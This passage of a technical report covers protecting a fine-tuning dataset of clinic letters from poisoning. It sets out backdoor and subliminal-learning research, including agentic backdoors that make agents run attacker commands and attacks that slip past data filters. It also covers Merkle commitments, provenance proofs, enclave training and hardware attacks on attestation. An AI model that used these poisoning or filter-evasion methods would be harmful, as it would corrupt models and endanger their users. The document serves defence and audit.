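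Developers increasingly use a model rather than a person to rate answers, and *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait passed from such a judge to a student through its scores alone. The conditions were narrow, though, and the researchers detected no transfer when they gave the same preference to a judge based on a different model.

Researchers disagree about how much of this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many. They found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation.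 In one test with Qwen, 50 per cent of answers mentioned wolves when the prompt was the same as in training, but only 13 per cent did when the researchers removed it, compared with 9 per cent before any training.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* mentions another group that found the effect only under low-rank training but treated this as a clue to how the effect works, not as a reason to dismiss it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites further work suggesting that the effect is brittle. By contrast, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in all eight new tasks it tested and describes a method of preventing it. It is unclear whether the LoRA explanation covers the original study's main experiments, because those experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service on models the service no longer offers, and OpenAI doesn't publish how the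 service works.

"Artifact" may be the wrong word for something that depends on LoRA, because LoRA takes little compute and is very common. But the effect seems to need a teacher and student from the same model, suitable settings, and similar prompts, so an attacker couldn't rely on it. It is more worrying as an accident. Suppose one of the nine suppliers ran short of letters and had a language model write 5,000 more. The developer might find nothing wrong by reading them, so it should ask which model wrote them, test that model for odd behaviour, and be especially careful if that is the model being fine-tuned next.

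### Insiders and compromised tools

An insider at the developer may already have permission to change the training data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers usually assume an outside attacker controls at most 5 per cent of the data, because a larger share might alert the people building the model. That limit doesn't apply if the builder is the attacker. An employee acting alone falls between these two cases, since colleagues may notice a large change but probably not 250 altered letters.

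An attacker can get much the same access by compromising software that the developer uses, as the LiteLLM attack showed. A program that removes duplicates or converts text into numbers handles every record, so a tampered version could poison the data that reach the model even if the suppliers' original files are clean. An auditor who inspected only those files would miss the poisoning.

Inside a company, tampering can leave traces in access logs, the history of code changes, and hashes taken before and after each step. The developer can also rerun a step on a separate machine with a trusted copy of the software and compare the results. This evidence is good for catching a junior engineer, but much weaker against an administrator who can edit the logs and replace the recorded hashes, unless somebody outside the company has copies.

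### Why the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled, often 0.1 per cent. By that measure, large models look fairly safe. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained used 260 billion tokens, so an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study to control 0.1 per cent of its data. For their smallest model at its standard amount of training, the attacker would need about 7,000.

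They tested this by training 72 models in four sizes. For the two smallest sizes, they also halved and doubled the amount of clean text, which made hardly any difference. The attack on the largest model took 250 documents rather than 155,000. They found the same pattern when they continued training an existing model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. They also found it when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, even though they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

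A developer therefore can't protect itself by adding clean data. If our developer doubled its dataset to about two million letters, the 250 poisoned ones would probably work just as well and would be twice as hard to find. Even a filter that removes 99 per cent of poison will let through 1,000 documents if an attacker can post 100,000.

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model learns the behaviour only after a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned examples. The trigger almost never appears in clean text, which probably also helps the attacker, because even a billion ordinary documents can't teach the model the right response to a phrase that none of them contains.

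*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found, across 161 fine-tuning runs, that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. But no attack worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, so the number needed isn't always 250.

For attacks without a trigger, the poisoned share of the data may still matter. A false article about vaccines has to compete with all the accurate ones, and a larger dataset contains more of those. Alber and colleagues seem to have assumed this. According to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, they estimated that attacking a model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 false articles, twenty times the 2,000 they used with about a twentieth of the text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*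 (2026) likewise describes the general loss of quality from corrupted text as depending on its share of the data. The faulty reasoning that Xie and colleagues planted stopped working when there were correct samples to counter it. So the number of poisoned samples seems to decide whether a backdoor works, while their share matters more when the attacker wants to change what a model says about a subject that the clean data also cover. This is still a guess from a few experiments on fairly small models.

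### What the 250-document study left open

Souly and colleagues tested the 250 documents only on a very simple behaviour, printing gibberish. Getting a model to quietly give a patient the wrong dose or send a file to a stranger would be much more harmful and is probably harder. Their largest model was also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes both limitations and concludes that the result makes attacks on the data pipeline more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

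They also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. It might not, since the backdoor slowly weakened when they gave the language-switching model at least 1,700 more steps of clean training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both the harder behaviour and the later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command the attacker chose.

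The backdoor survived the clean training and was stronger in the larger models. When the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, the smallest model ran the attacker's command on 13 per cent of the test prompts, the middle one on 52 per cent and the largest on 93 per cent. With an artificial trigger, the largest ran it on only about 10 per cent. These figures overstate how often a single attempt would succeed, because Hu and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt worked. But an attacker whose target has thousands of users also gets many attempts.

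The dose, roughly 500,000 short documents, was much larger than in the 250-document study. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the artificial trigger, and the largest model ran the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. They ran this test only once, so the exact figure is unreliable. But those 2,500 documents contained about as much text as the 250 longer ones that reliably produced gibberish, so an attacker who wants something more useful than gibberish may need far more poisoned text.

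*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found, by contrast, that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers added slanted comments to public discussions in the training data to make models prefer one of two things, such as one company over another. With 0.1 per cent poison, their smallest model, with 65 million weights, chose the favoured one 74 per cent of the time, up from 55. After fine-tuning, about 40 per cent of the effect remained in that model, but less than 15 per cent remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights.

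The two results may be compatible. A general preference can show up in many kinds of answers, so ordinary fine-tuning has many chances to change it. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and the clean examples don't contain the trigger. If this is right, later training offers some protection against propaganda but little against backdoors. Neither study included a model close to the size of the leading ones, so a buyer can't assume that size helps or hurts.

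### How many letters an auditor would have to read

A random sample of 1,000 letters has about a 99.905 per cent chance of missing any given poisoned letter. The chance of missing all 250 is 0.99905^250, or about 79 per cent, so the auditor has about a 21 per cent chance of picking at least one. With a sample of 10,000 letters, that chance rises to about 91 per cent.

This assumes that the auditor recognises every poisoned letter they read, which is reasonable if the letter ends in gibberish but not if it recommends a slightly wrong dose. The table also shows the results for an auditor who recognises only one poisoned letter in ten, and how long the work takes at two minutes a letter.

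| Letters read | Chance of finding poison, if the reader always recognises it | Chance, if the reader recognises one in ten | Time, in 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21% | 2% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 21% | 8 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 83 |

Finding one poisoned letter also doesn't mean finding them all. An auditor who reads 10,000 letters will find two or three poisoned ones on average, leaving about 247 in the dataset. To remove them all by reading, someone would have to read more than a million letters without making a mistake.

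But finding one can save a lot of work, because it points to a supplier. If a supplier of average size sent all 250, reading 1,000 of its letters gives an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one, again assuming the reader recognises it. The auditor should start with any supplier that has had a break-in or can't explain where its letters came from.

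## Committing to the dataset and screening it before training

An auditor who spends weeks checking letters needs assurance that the developer will train on those same letters. The developer can provide this assurance by publishing a commitment to the whole dataset before the audit starts, which takes few resources and works very well. Finding poison in the committed data is much harder, especially if few people are allowed to read the letters.

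### Building the Merkle tree

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets anyone check a single letter without having all the others. If the developer instead hashed all the letters as one long file, checking one letter would require every other letter to recompute the hash.

Suppose there are only four letters. The developer hashes each letter with its own salt, a long random number, to get the hashes A, B, C and D. It hashes A and B together to get AB, C and D to get CD, and AB and CD to get the Merkle root, a single hash that commits to all four letters. To prove that the third letter is in the set, the developer gives the auditor the letter, its salt, D and AB. The auditor computes C from the letter and its salt, CD from C and D, and the root from AB and CD, then checks that the result matches the published root.

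With ‖ meaning "followed by", the two rules are:

- leaf = SHA-256(0 ‖ salt ‖ letter)
- parent = SHA-256(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a letter.

Each doubling of the dataset adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. The invented example has 1,048,576 (2^20) letters, so a membership proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, plus the letter and its salt. Changing one comma in one letter changes the root, so the developer can't secretly swap one letter for another. The whole tree contains 2,097,151 hashes and takes up about 67 megabytes, and a laptop can build it in minutes.

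### Why every letter needs its own salt

Clinics write many letters from templates. Suppose an employer knows an employee's name, the clinic and its template, "Dear [name], your HIV test on [date] was [result]". With 365 possible dates and two possible results, there are only 730 possible letters. If the developer published unsalted hashes, the employer could hash all 730 letters and see which one was in the tree. If the letter also contained a date of birth that the employer didn't know, there would be about 27 million possibilities, which a modern graphics card can hash in well under a second.

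Keeping the leaves private doesn't solve this, because every membership proof contains the hash of a neighbouring letter. In the example with four letters, an auditor who checks the third receives D, the hash of the fourth, and could test guesses against it. With a 32-byte salt, the auditor would also have to guess the salt, which has 2^256 possible values.

Each letter needs its own salt, because if they all shared one, opening any letter would reveal the salt for the rest. The developer can store a million salts in about 34 megabytes, or compute each one from a secret key and the letter's number.

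### Signatures, dates and records of origin

The root doesn't show who made it or when. Each of the nine suppliers should therefore build a tree from its own letters before delivery and sign both the root and the number of letters. If the developer keeps the suppliers' salts and the order of the letters, it can reuse their leaves in its own tree. The auditor can then use the 1,048,576 leaves and the nine signed roots to confirm, without reading any letters, that the developer's dataset contains everything the suppliers delivered and nothing else.

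A timestamp proves that the root existed by a certain date. The developer can send the root to a timestamping service, which adds the date and signs both, or publish it in a newspaper. Without a timestamp, a developer caught with poisoned data could assemble a clean dataset afterwards and claim to have trained on it.

The hashes stop matching as soon as the developer cleans the data, because a corrected file has a different hash from the original. So the developer also needs a log of every change. In-toto, an open-source framework for software, shows how to keep one. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record containing the hashes of its input and output files. A checking program then confirms that the right people signed and that each step started with the files the previous one produced.

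This catches someone who edits letters between two steps, but not someone who has tampered with the program that performs a step, because the operator will unknowingly sign the poisoned output.

Signing also works for finished models. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in 2025. The software hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. The same method works for a folder of data. By default, the software uses Sigstore, a service that keeps a public log of who signed and when. A developer that wants to hide an unreleased model's existence can sign with its own key instead.

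The US National Security Agency gave similar advice in *AI Data Security* (May 2025), written with CISA, the FBI and the cyber-security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies recommend that organisations sign the original data and that anyone who later revises it sign the revision, preferably with signatures expected to withstand quantum computers. They also recommend keeping the data's history in an append-only database, where people can add entries but not alter them. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate, and if the check fails it should abort the run and audit the whole database.

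An append-only record seems to conflict with a patient's right to have a letter deleted, and the agencies accept that developers may have to delete some material. Salted hashes make this easier because the developer can delete the letter and its salt but leave the old hash in the record. Without the salt, nobody can use the hash to check guesses about what the letter said.

Some of the agencies' advice is weaker. They suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material, but a supplier that hasn't noticed the poison can honestly sign this. They also suggest adding clean data to dilute a small number of poisoned examples. The 250-document experiment, published later in 2025, is strong evidence that this doesn't work against simple backdoors.

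The commitment covers the 250 poisoned letters just as it covers the clean ones, so they too have valid membership proofs and nothing suspicious in their history. The commitment does help if somebody discovers the trigger a year later, because the developer can search the committed letters for it, and the supplier that signed for the poisoned ones can't deny having sent them.

### Proving where hidden data came from

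Outsiders sometimes want to know something about a dataset they aren't allowed to see. For example, an artist may want to know whether a model was trained on her pictures. In *PoT*, Sun and Zhang (2023) proposed a system in which the developer must prove that a given item is or isn't in the training set.

Proving that a record is absent from the dataset requires a different kind of tree, because in an ordinary Merkle tree the record could be under any leaf that the developer hasn't opened. The usual solution is to let each record's hash determine its place in the tree, so the developer can prove that a record is absent by showing that its place is empty. Sun and Zhang tested their proofs on a training set of 50,000 small images. With SHA-256, the proof that ten images were absent contained 147 hashes and took about a millisecond to check. The proof that ten images were present contained 2,530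 hashes and took 79 milliseconds.

Random salts prevent this, because nobody can work out where a letter should be without knowing its salt. Sun and Zhang rely on the hash function to hide the other records, which is reasonable for private photographs but not for letters written from a template. A developer could use a secret key to compute each letter's place and prove each time that it did so correctly, but this requires more cryptography.

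*ZKPROV* has a more ambitious aim, which is to prove that an answer came from a model trained on an approved dataset. An authority such as a hospital builds a tree over its records, adds a description (for instance "cancer, female, over 65") and signs the root and the description together. The model's provider checks the signature, fine-tunes a base model, and subtracts the old weights from the new ones. For each layer of the model it generates a list of random-looking numbers, multiplies each weight change by the corresponding number, and adds up the products. If ΔW is the list of changes in a layer and v is the list of numbers, the total is

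B = ΔW₁v₁ + ΔW₂v₂ + … + ΔW_d v_d

The designers of the scheme call B a binding value. With each answer, the provider proves four things in zero knowledge:

- The authority signed the hidden root and description.
- The provider calculated the binding values correctly.
- The weight changes really are the difference between its model and the base model.
- A hash links the hidden description to this question and this answer.

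The scheme proves that the provider has a genuine signed description of a dataset and has committed to some weights. It doesn't prove that the provider trained the model on that dataset, though the designers claim that the model could not have reached its state without the approved data. None of the four statements is about the records or the training. A provider could obtain the hospital's signed root, fine-tune the model on pirated textbooks, and still pass every check, because it can calculate a binding value for any weight changes. The checks also don't establish that the committed model wrote the answer. The formal security theorem covers only one kind of cheating, which is using a root and description that the authority never signed. The designers suggest combining the scheme with separate proofs of training and of the model's answers, which would have to provide most of the assurance.

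The speed figures are doubtful too. The designers report in one place that proving a 32-layer model took 1.45 seconds, but give about 122 seconds in a comparison with other systems. Their timings for 8, 16 and 32 layers also match their timings for one, two and three datasets to the hundredth of a millisecond.

A protocol from a Delft University of Technology master's thesis, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), proves more, but about much simpler models. The thesis considers a bank that suspects a financial start-up of training a model on stolen customer records. Publishing the records to prove its case would violate the customers' privacy again, so the bank posts a commitment to them on a public ledger before the training. The start-up posts a commitment to its own training data and later supplies a proof, which an auditor checks against both commitments.

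The proof shows that the start-up calculated each training step correctly from the data it committed to, and which of those data are also in the bank's committed set. The auditor sees none of the records. This works for linear and logistic regression, two old and simple statistical models. In tests on credit-card data with up to 23 facts per customer and 256 customers per step, the start-up needed about 3 seconds to prove a step and the auditor about half a second to check it. Each comparison with the bank's set added 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds. If the time and proof size per record stayed the same, comparing 1,048,576 letters would take about 80 minutes and produce 21 gigabytes of proofs. That is quite practical, but proving the training of a language model would not be.

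The Delft protocol also has a gap, which Sharma points out. The start-up commits to its data once by column, for the training proof, and once by row, for the comparison with the bank. The protocol assumes that both commitments contain the same data but doesn't enforce this. A dishonest start-up might therefore train on stolen records and offer legitimate ones for comparison. The comparison would presumably also miss a stolen record if the start-up had changed it slightly.

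### Screening when few people may read the letters

If no employee can add letters to the training set alone, a dishonest insider needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. The developer can have one person prepare each batch and another approve it, and set up the training program to reject any Merkle root that both people haven't signed. Carelessness is the more likely problem. Nobody can review 100,000 letters in an afternoon, so the approver needs a list of changes since the last approved version, broken down by supplier, and the power to refuse the batch.

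People who have to read letters can do it in a closed room, on a computer with no internet connection and no way to copy files. They leave their phones outside. They may leave with a list of the numbers of suspicious letters and a reason for each, after somebody from the supplier has checked that the reasons don't identify a patient. This protects the patients reasonably well, although a reader can still remember a famous name.

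Programs can read far more than people can, so the developer might run a filter inside an enclave that hides the letters from the host and outputs only the numbers of the rejected ones. Even those numbers can leak secrets, because a malicious filter could reject letter 4,001 if a certain politician has cancer and letter 4,002 if he doesn't. The suppliers should therefore inspect the filter's code before they send anything, and use attestation to check that the enclave is running that code. The NSA and its partners recommend secure enclaves for processing sensitive data.

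The filter can look for duplicates, near-duplicates and outliers, meaning letters that differ from most others in vocabulary, length or subject. Since a backdoor needs many examples with the same trigger, an unusual phrase that appears in 250 letters from one supplier and in none from the other eight deserves attention. The filter has to compare the text of the letters, not their hashes, because salts give identical letters different hashes.

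Outlier tests are unfair to patients with rare diseases. In a dataset made up mostly of letters about diabetes, they flag a letter about a disease that affects one person in a million. If the developer deletes everything flagged, the model will learn less about rare diseases.

### How well poison filters work

A filter's usefulness depends on both the share of poisoned records it catches and the share of clean records it flags by mistake. The effect of false alarms is easy to underestimate when poisoned records are rare. If a filter caught all 250 poisoned letters but also flagged 3.6 per cent of the clean ones, it would flag about 38,000 letters in total, of which only one in 152 would be poisoned.

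That false-alarm rate comes from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which tested filters on question-and-answer data for fine-tuning. One filter looked for words much more common than in ordinary data. Another was a language model that read 1,000 samples to identify suspicious themes and then removed matching records. Both caught every record in a standard poisoned set whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". On clean data, the word filter flagged 3.6 per cent of records and the language model 7.8 per cent.

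They then built an attack to get past such filters. They told a model to love some target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers looked harmless. In one record from the pro-British set, the question is what an API is and the answer is "A software intermediary." But other models fine-tuned on these answers also came to favour the target.

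None of these filters caught more than 6 per cent of the poisoned records, and they flagged clean ones at about the same rate. Telling the language model exactly how the attack worked and what the target was didn't help much. Without a serious defence, GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite in 80 per cent of its answers. That fell to 64 per cent after the fully informed filter and to 60 per cent after another model had reworded every training answer. Unlike the effect in the subliminal-learning experiments, the attack also worked between models from different companies, so a developer can't rule out this kind of transfer just by using a different model to write its data.

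The attack wouldn't work with 250 letters in a million, because its effect depended on the share of records that were poisoned rather than the number. In most of the experiments, every training record was poisoned. A version with a trigger used a dataset that was half poisoned. The attack therefore mainly threatens someone who buys a complete fine-tuning set from one source. Draganov and colleagues didn't test whether human readers would notice anything.

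Other attacks get past filters with much less poison. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied a contributor who wants to steal other contributors' data. The contributor submits ordinary maths questions with answers and, for each question, adds a second record in which someone asks for a question on that topic and receives the same question as the reply. This teaches the model to recite questions from its training data. With 50 such records, the share of other contributors' questions that the attacker could extract almost word for word rose from 2.4 to 8.8 per cent in one model.

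Furukawa and Oprea tried several filters on sets of 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean records. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of poisoned records a filter catches with the share of flagged records that are actually poisoned. A filter that caught 38 of the 100 poisoned records and wrongly flagged 62 clean ones would score about the same.

A common test flags text with high perplexity, which means that a language model predicts it badly. This is a reasonable way to catch gibberish, but *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes poison that is easier to predict than the clean data around it. With false alarms limited to 5 per cent, the perplexity filter caught 2.8 per cent of the poison in one dataset and none in two others. Another filter, which flagged records that a partly trained model predicted badly, rated almost all the poison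 as less suspicious than the clean data. Reversing that filter would have caught nearly all of the poison, but a defender doesn't know in advance whether to flag high or low scores, and the next attacker can write poison that scores in the middle.

Applied to the invented dataset, the measured rates would give the following results, again with two minutes to read each flagged letter.

| Filter and poison | Poisoned letters caught, of 250 | Clean letters flagged | Time to read them all, in 40-hour weeks |
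|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual words, obvious trigger (Draganov and colleagues) | 250 | 38,000 | 32 |
| Unusual words, disguised attack (Draganov and colleagues) | 10 to 13 | 38,000 | 31 |
| Language model, obvious trigger (Draganov and colleagues) | 250 | 82,000 | 68 |
| Language model, disguised attack (Draganov and colleagues) | 0 to 3 | 82,000 | 68 |
| Perplexity, fluent poison (*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*) | 0 to 7 | up to 52,000 | up to 44 |

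These rates come from other kinds of text and may be quite different for clinic letters. Still, a filter is useful against a clumsy attacker. If it catches every poisoned letter, it cuts the reading from about 874 weeks to 32. The developer could also delete all 38,000 flagged letters unread and lose less than 4 per cent of its data. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an ordinary quality classifier also rated every poisoned text as low quality, though the researchers had not tried to disguise them.

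Mixing data from different suppliers may increase false alarms. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned pictures that removed 5 to 10 per cent of the data in clean datasets from a single source, but 20 per cent in a clean dataset combined from several. If text filters behave similarly, the developer should screen each supplier's letters separately before combining them, and then compare the suppliers.

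### Quality filters and deliberate errors

Developers of large models already filter web text for bad writing and broken code, but not for poison. People who object to AI companies taking their work now exploit this gap. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied Poison Fountain, a service that generates text and code with deliberate mistakes for website owners to feed to crawlers. In a sample checked by hand, about two thirds of the code files contained errors such as reversed logic or commands that don't exist.

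They ran this material through copies of four public filtering systems. The system for code accepted 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's files and 95.0 per cent of ordinary GitHub files. The three systems for text accepted 0.1, 13.0 and 50.8 per cent of its prose. The main reason for rejection was a rule that most words must contain a letter of the alphabet. That rule rejected genuine technical manuals even more often, so the low figures offer little reassurance.

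Whether a page passed depended more on its punctuation than on whether it was true. Zhang and colleagues also tested pages of nonsense that programs generate to waste crawlers' time. In one format, 91.9 per cent of the pages passed one of the text systems when their paragraphs ended with full stops, compared with 16.4 per cent when they didn't. One such page had already reached FineWeb, a widely used public training set. Zhang and colleagues didn't train any models on the material, so it is unclear how much harm it does.

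Replacing the rules with a language model that checks facts may not help much yet. When six language models looked for the same errors as the human checkers, their agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans agreed with one another at 0.92. This is a reason to have a few doctors in the closed room for the clinic letters.

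A supplier can also exploit a filter. Developers often buy more fine-tuning data than they need and use a program to pick the most useful records. According to *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026), a supplier that adapts its records to the program can make it pick harmful ones over others, so a program that is better at finding useful data isn't necessarily safer. If the developer tells suppliers which records it rejected and why, a dishonest supplier can use that information to get harmful records past the filter.

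### Proving that a filter ran on every letter

The hospital may want proof that the developer screened the letters at all. The developer can publish one Merkle root for the letters it received, another for the letters it accepted, and a commitment to the filter program. It then has to prove that it ran this program on every letter under the first root, and that the second root covers all the letters the program accepted and no others. Without the last condition, the developer could add letters that never went through the filter.

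The auditor could check this by rerunning the filter in the closed room. If the auditor isn't allowed to see the letters, an enclave can sign a statement that it ran the committed program on the committed data. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. Sun and Zhang propose one for statistical tests and cleaning methods, but they measured only their membership proofs. Proofs would be very slow for a filter that is itself a large language model. The comparison in *ZKPROV* lists 620 seconds for one system that proves a language model's output, and at that rate one machine would need about 20 years for a million letters.

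If the developer chooses the filter after seeing the letters, it can choose one that lets its own poison through. A dishonest supplier who knows the filter before delivering can also write poisoned letters that pass it. The developer can reduce both risks by committing to the filter without revealing it, then waiting for the suppliers to commit to their letters before opening its commitment. This works properly only once, because the suppliers then know the filter.

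Sun and Zhang's method would let a developer prove that the declared tests had found no poisoning in its training set. This is weaker than their claim that the developer could prove the set is free from poisoning. Even if a developer proved that it had run the public code filter on every file from Poison Fountain, 93.6 per cent of those files would still be in its training set.

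## Training on data that the machine's operator cannot read

After the suppliers have committed to their letters and the developer has screened those letters, they go to the computers that will train the model. In the invented example, these computers belong to the host, whose administrators can normally read anything on them. Encrypting the files on disk doesn't prevent this, because the training program has to decrypt them to use them. The developer can instead train inside hardware that locks the host out, or split the data among several computers so that none of them holds anything readable.

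### Training inside an enclave

Newer server processors from Intel and AMD can protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system running on a real one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host computer's software doesn't have. Language models are trained on graphics processors (GPUs), and recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU.

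The developer packs the operating system, the training program and its software libraries into one file. Anyone with a copy can compute its hash, known as the measurement, and the processor computes the same hash when the host starts the virtual machine. Somebody has to read the code beforehand, because a program that leaks the letters also has a valid measurement. The nine suppliers might leave this to the auditor. The trainer can keep its settings secret by sending them encrypted later, as long as the approved code limits what they can change.

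The next step is attestation. The program inside the virtual machine creates a public and private key pair. The processor then signs a statement containing the measurement, the public key and a random number that the supplier has just sent, which stops the host from reusing an old statement. The supplier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the approved one. The GPU needs its own attestation. _PAL*M_ (2026), a scheme for attesting to properties of generative models, requires the virtual machine to obtain a token from the GPU showing that the GPU's firmware and settings are as expected.

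Until now the letters have been encrypted on the host's disks, with a different key for each supplier. A supplier that is satisfied with the attestation encrypts its key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it to the machine. If the host has changed even one line of the program, the measurement is different and the supplier does not send its key.

The virtual machine decrypts the letters in its protected memory, checks them against the published Merkle root, and re-encrypts them before sending them to the GPU. The encryption method adds a tag to each message so the GPU can detect tampering in transit. This protection slowed the connection from 51.6 gigabytes per second to 3.5 in tests reported in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). But if each letter takes up three kilobytes, all 1,048,576 letters still reach the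 GPU in under a second.

Training then runs as usual, with encryption on the links between GPUs. Long runs save checkpoints to disk in case a machine fails. The virtual machine has to encrypt these checkpoints, and it has to number them so that the host can't restore an old one and undo part of the training.

At the end of training, the program writes a record containing the Merkle root of the letters, the measurement of the code, the settings and seeds, and a hash of the weights. The processor's measurement covers only the software loaded at the start, so the program has to record the rest. Intel's signed statement has room for 64 bytes chosen by the program, which is enough for a hash of the record. The program then encrypts the weights for the trainer, and the virtual machine shuts down.

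An auditor who trusts the chips can conclude that this code turned these letters, including the 250 poisoned ones, into these weights.

### How much slower training becomes

The best measurement on current hardware also comes from Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. They trained models with about 41 and 43 billion weights on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off. Protection slowed training by 10 to 13 per cent, so a run of 100 hours would take roughly 110 to 115. They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs and found that calculation inside each GPU was about as fast with protection as without it.

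An earlier paper, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger slowdown. Protected training on four GPUs took on average 8.68 times as long as unprotected training, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019.

Lee and colleagues studied a common arrangement in which each GPU holds a copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs then combine their adjustments to the weights by passing pieces around a ring. The researchers count 4(n − 1) encryption and decryption operations for each exchange among n GPUs. GPT-2 XL needs 142 exchanges per batch, so four GPUs need 142 × 4 × 3 = 1,704 operations. Sending fewer, larger pieces reduced the slowdown from 41.6 times to about three times.

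These figures come from an emulation. NVIDIA had not released the software for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs. They compared the emulation with a real H100 GPU in confidential mode and got similar times. But that check used a single GPU, so it couldn't cover the traffic between GPUs, which caused nearly all the slowdown. For GPT-2 XL, they also gave each GPU only one text at a time, so each GPU did little calculation relative to the time spent on each exchange.

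Asad and Grunseid found that encryption slowed the links between GPUs by only 10 to 18 per cent on real B200s, so their figure of 10 to 13 per cent is the better guide for one machine. The largest language models are trained on thousands of GPUs in many machines, which neither group measured. Lee and colleagues expect encrypted training at that scale to be much slower, because data travelling between machines has to pass through the CPUs, which would have to encrypt it.

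Protection also makes it harder for engineers to find out why a program is slow. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's profiling tools turn off much of their tracing, because detailed timings can leak secrets.

### Attacks on the hardware

The host owns the machine and can open the case, and most of the physical attacks published in 2025 and 2026 exploit this. A processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the memory modules plug into sockets, so someone can put a small circuit board between a module and its socket to watch or redirect the traffic.

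*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's protected virtual machines, lists three of these attacks. BadRAM and Battering RAM make the processor treat two memory addresses as different when they lead to the same place. TEE.fail monitors encrypted data moving to and from DDR5, the current generation of memory. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) lists a fourth attack, WireTap, which targets SGX, an older Intel technology.

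TEE.fail is especially serious for the letters. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), patterns in the encrypted data let attackers extract a complete certification key from Intel's system. With such a key, a host could forge an attestation for a machine that has no protection. The supplier would see a valid signature and the right measurement, and hand over the decryption key for its letters. Forging the virtual machine's attestation would also make the GPU's protection useless, because the host would control the software that sends data to the GPU.

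*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes another attack, which needs only software. The researchers ran their own code on the security processor in AMD's EPYC Milan server chips and read out the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. A host with this seed could make a chip running old, vulnerable firmware appear up to date.

Intel and AMD have replied that they did not design the technology to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD has still addressed some of the weaknesses, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* calls its mitigations selective. One defence checks for duplicate memory addresses when the machine starts, and a cheap device can get past it by activating after the check.

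A manufacturer can reasonably limit what it promises, but this limit excludes the party the suppliers worry about most. An enclave still protects the letters from a curious administrator, the host's other customers, and a thief who copies the disks. It protects them much less well from a host willing to take its own servers apart.

The suppliers can reduce the risk by choosing a host with a reputation to lose and requiring that nobody work on the machines alone. They can also accept attestations only from chips that the host has registered in advance, so that a key stolen from some other machine is useless. *Proof of Cloud* aims to assure users that a protected virtual machine is running in a data centre, which would help against a forger whose server is somewhere else, but not against a dishonest data centre.

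### Calculating with split numbers

The three clinics that added up their cases by exchanging random-looking pieces were using secret sharing. To train a model this way, each supplier splits its data into pieces and sends one piece to each of several servers, preferably run by companies that wouldn't collude. Addition is easy because each server can add its own pieces, but training consists largely of multiplications, which are harder.

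Suppose two servers need to multiply 6, a weight, by 4, a number from a letter, without either server learning the weight or the number. They first create pieces of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. Neither server knows any of the totals in the last column.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Hidden total |
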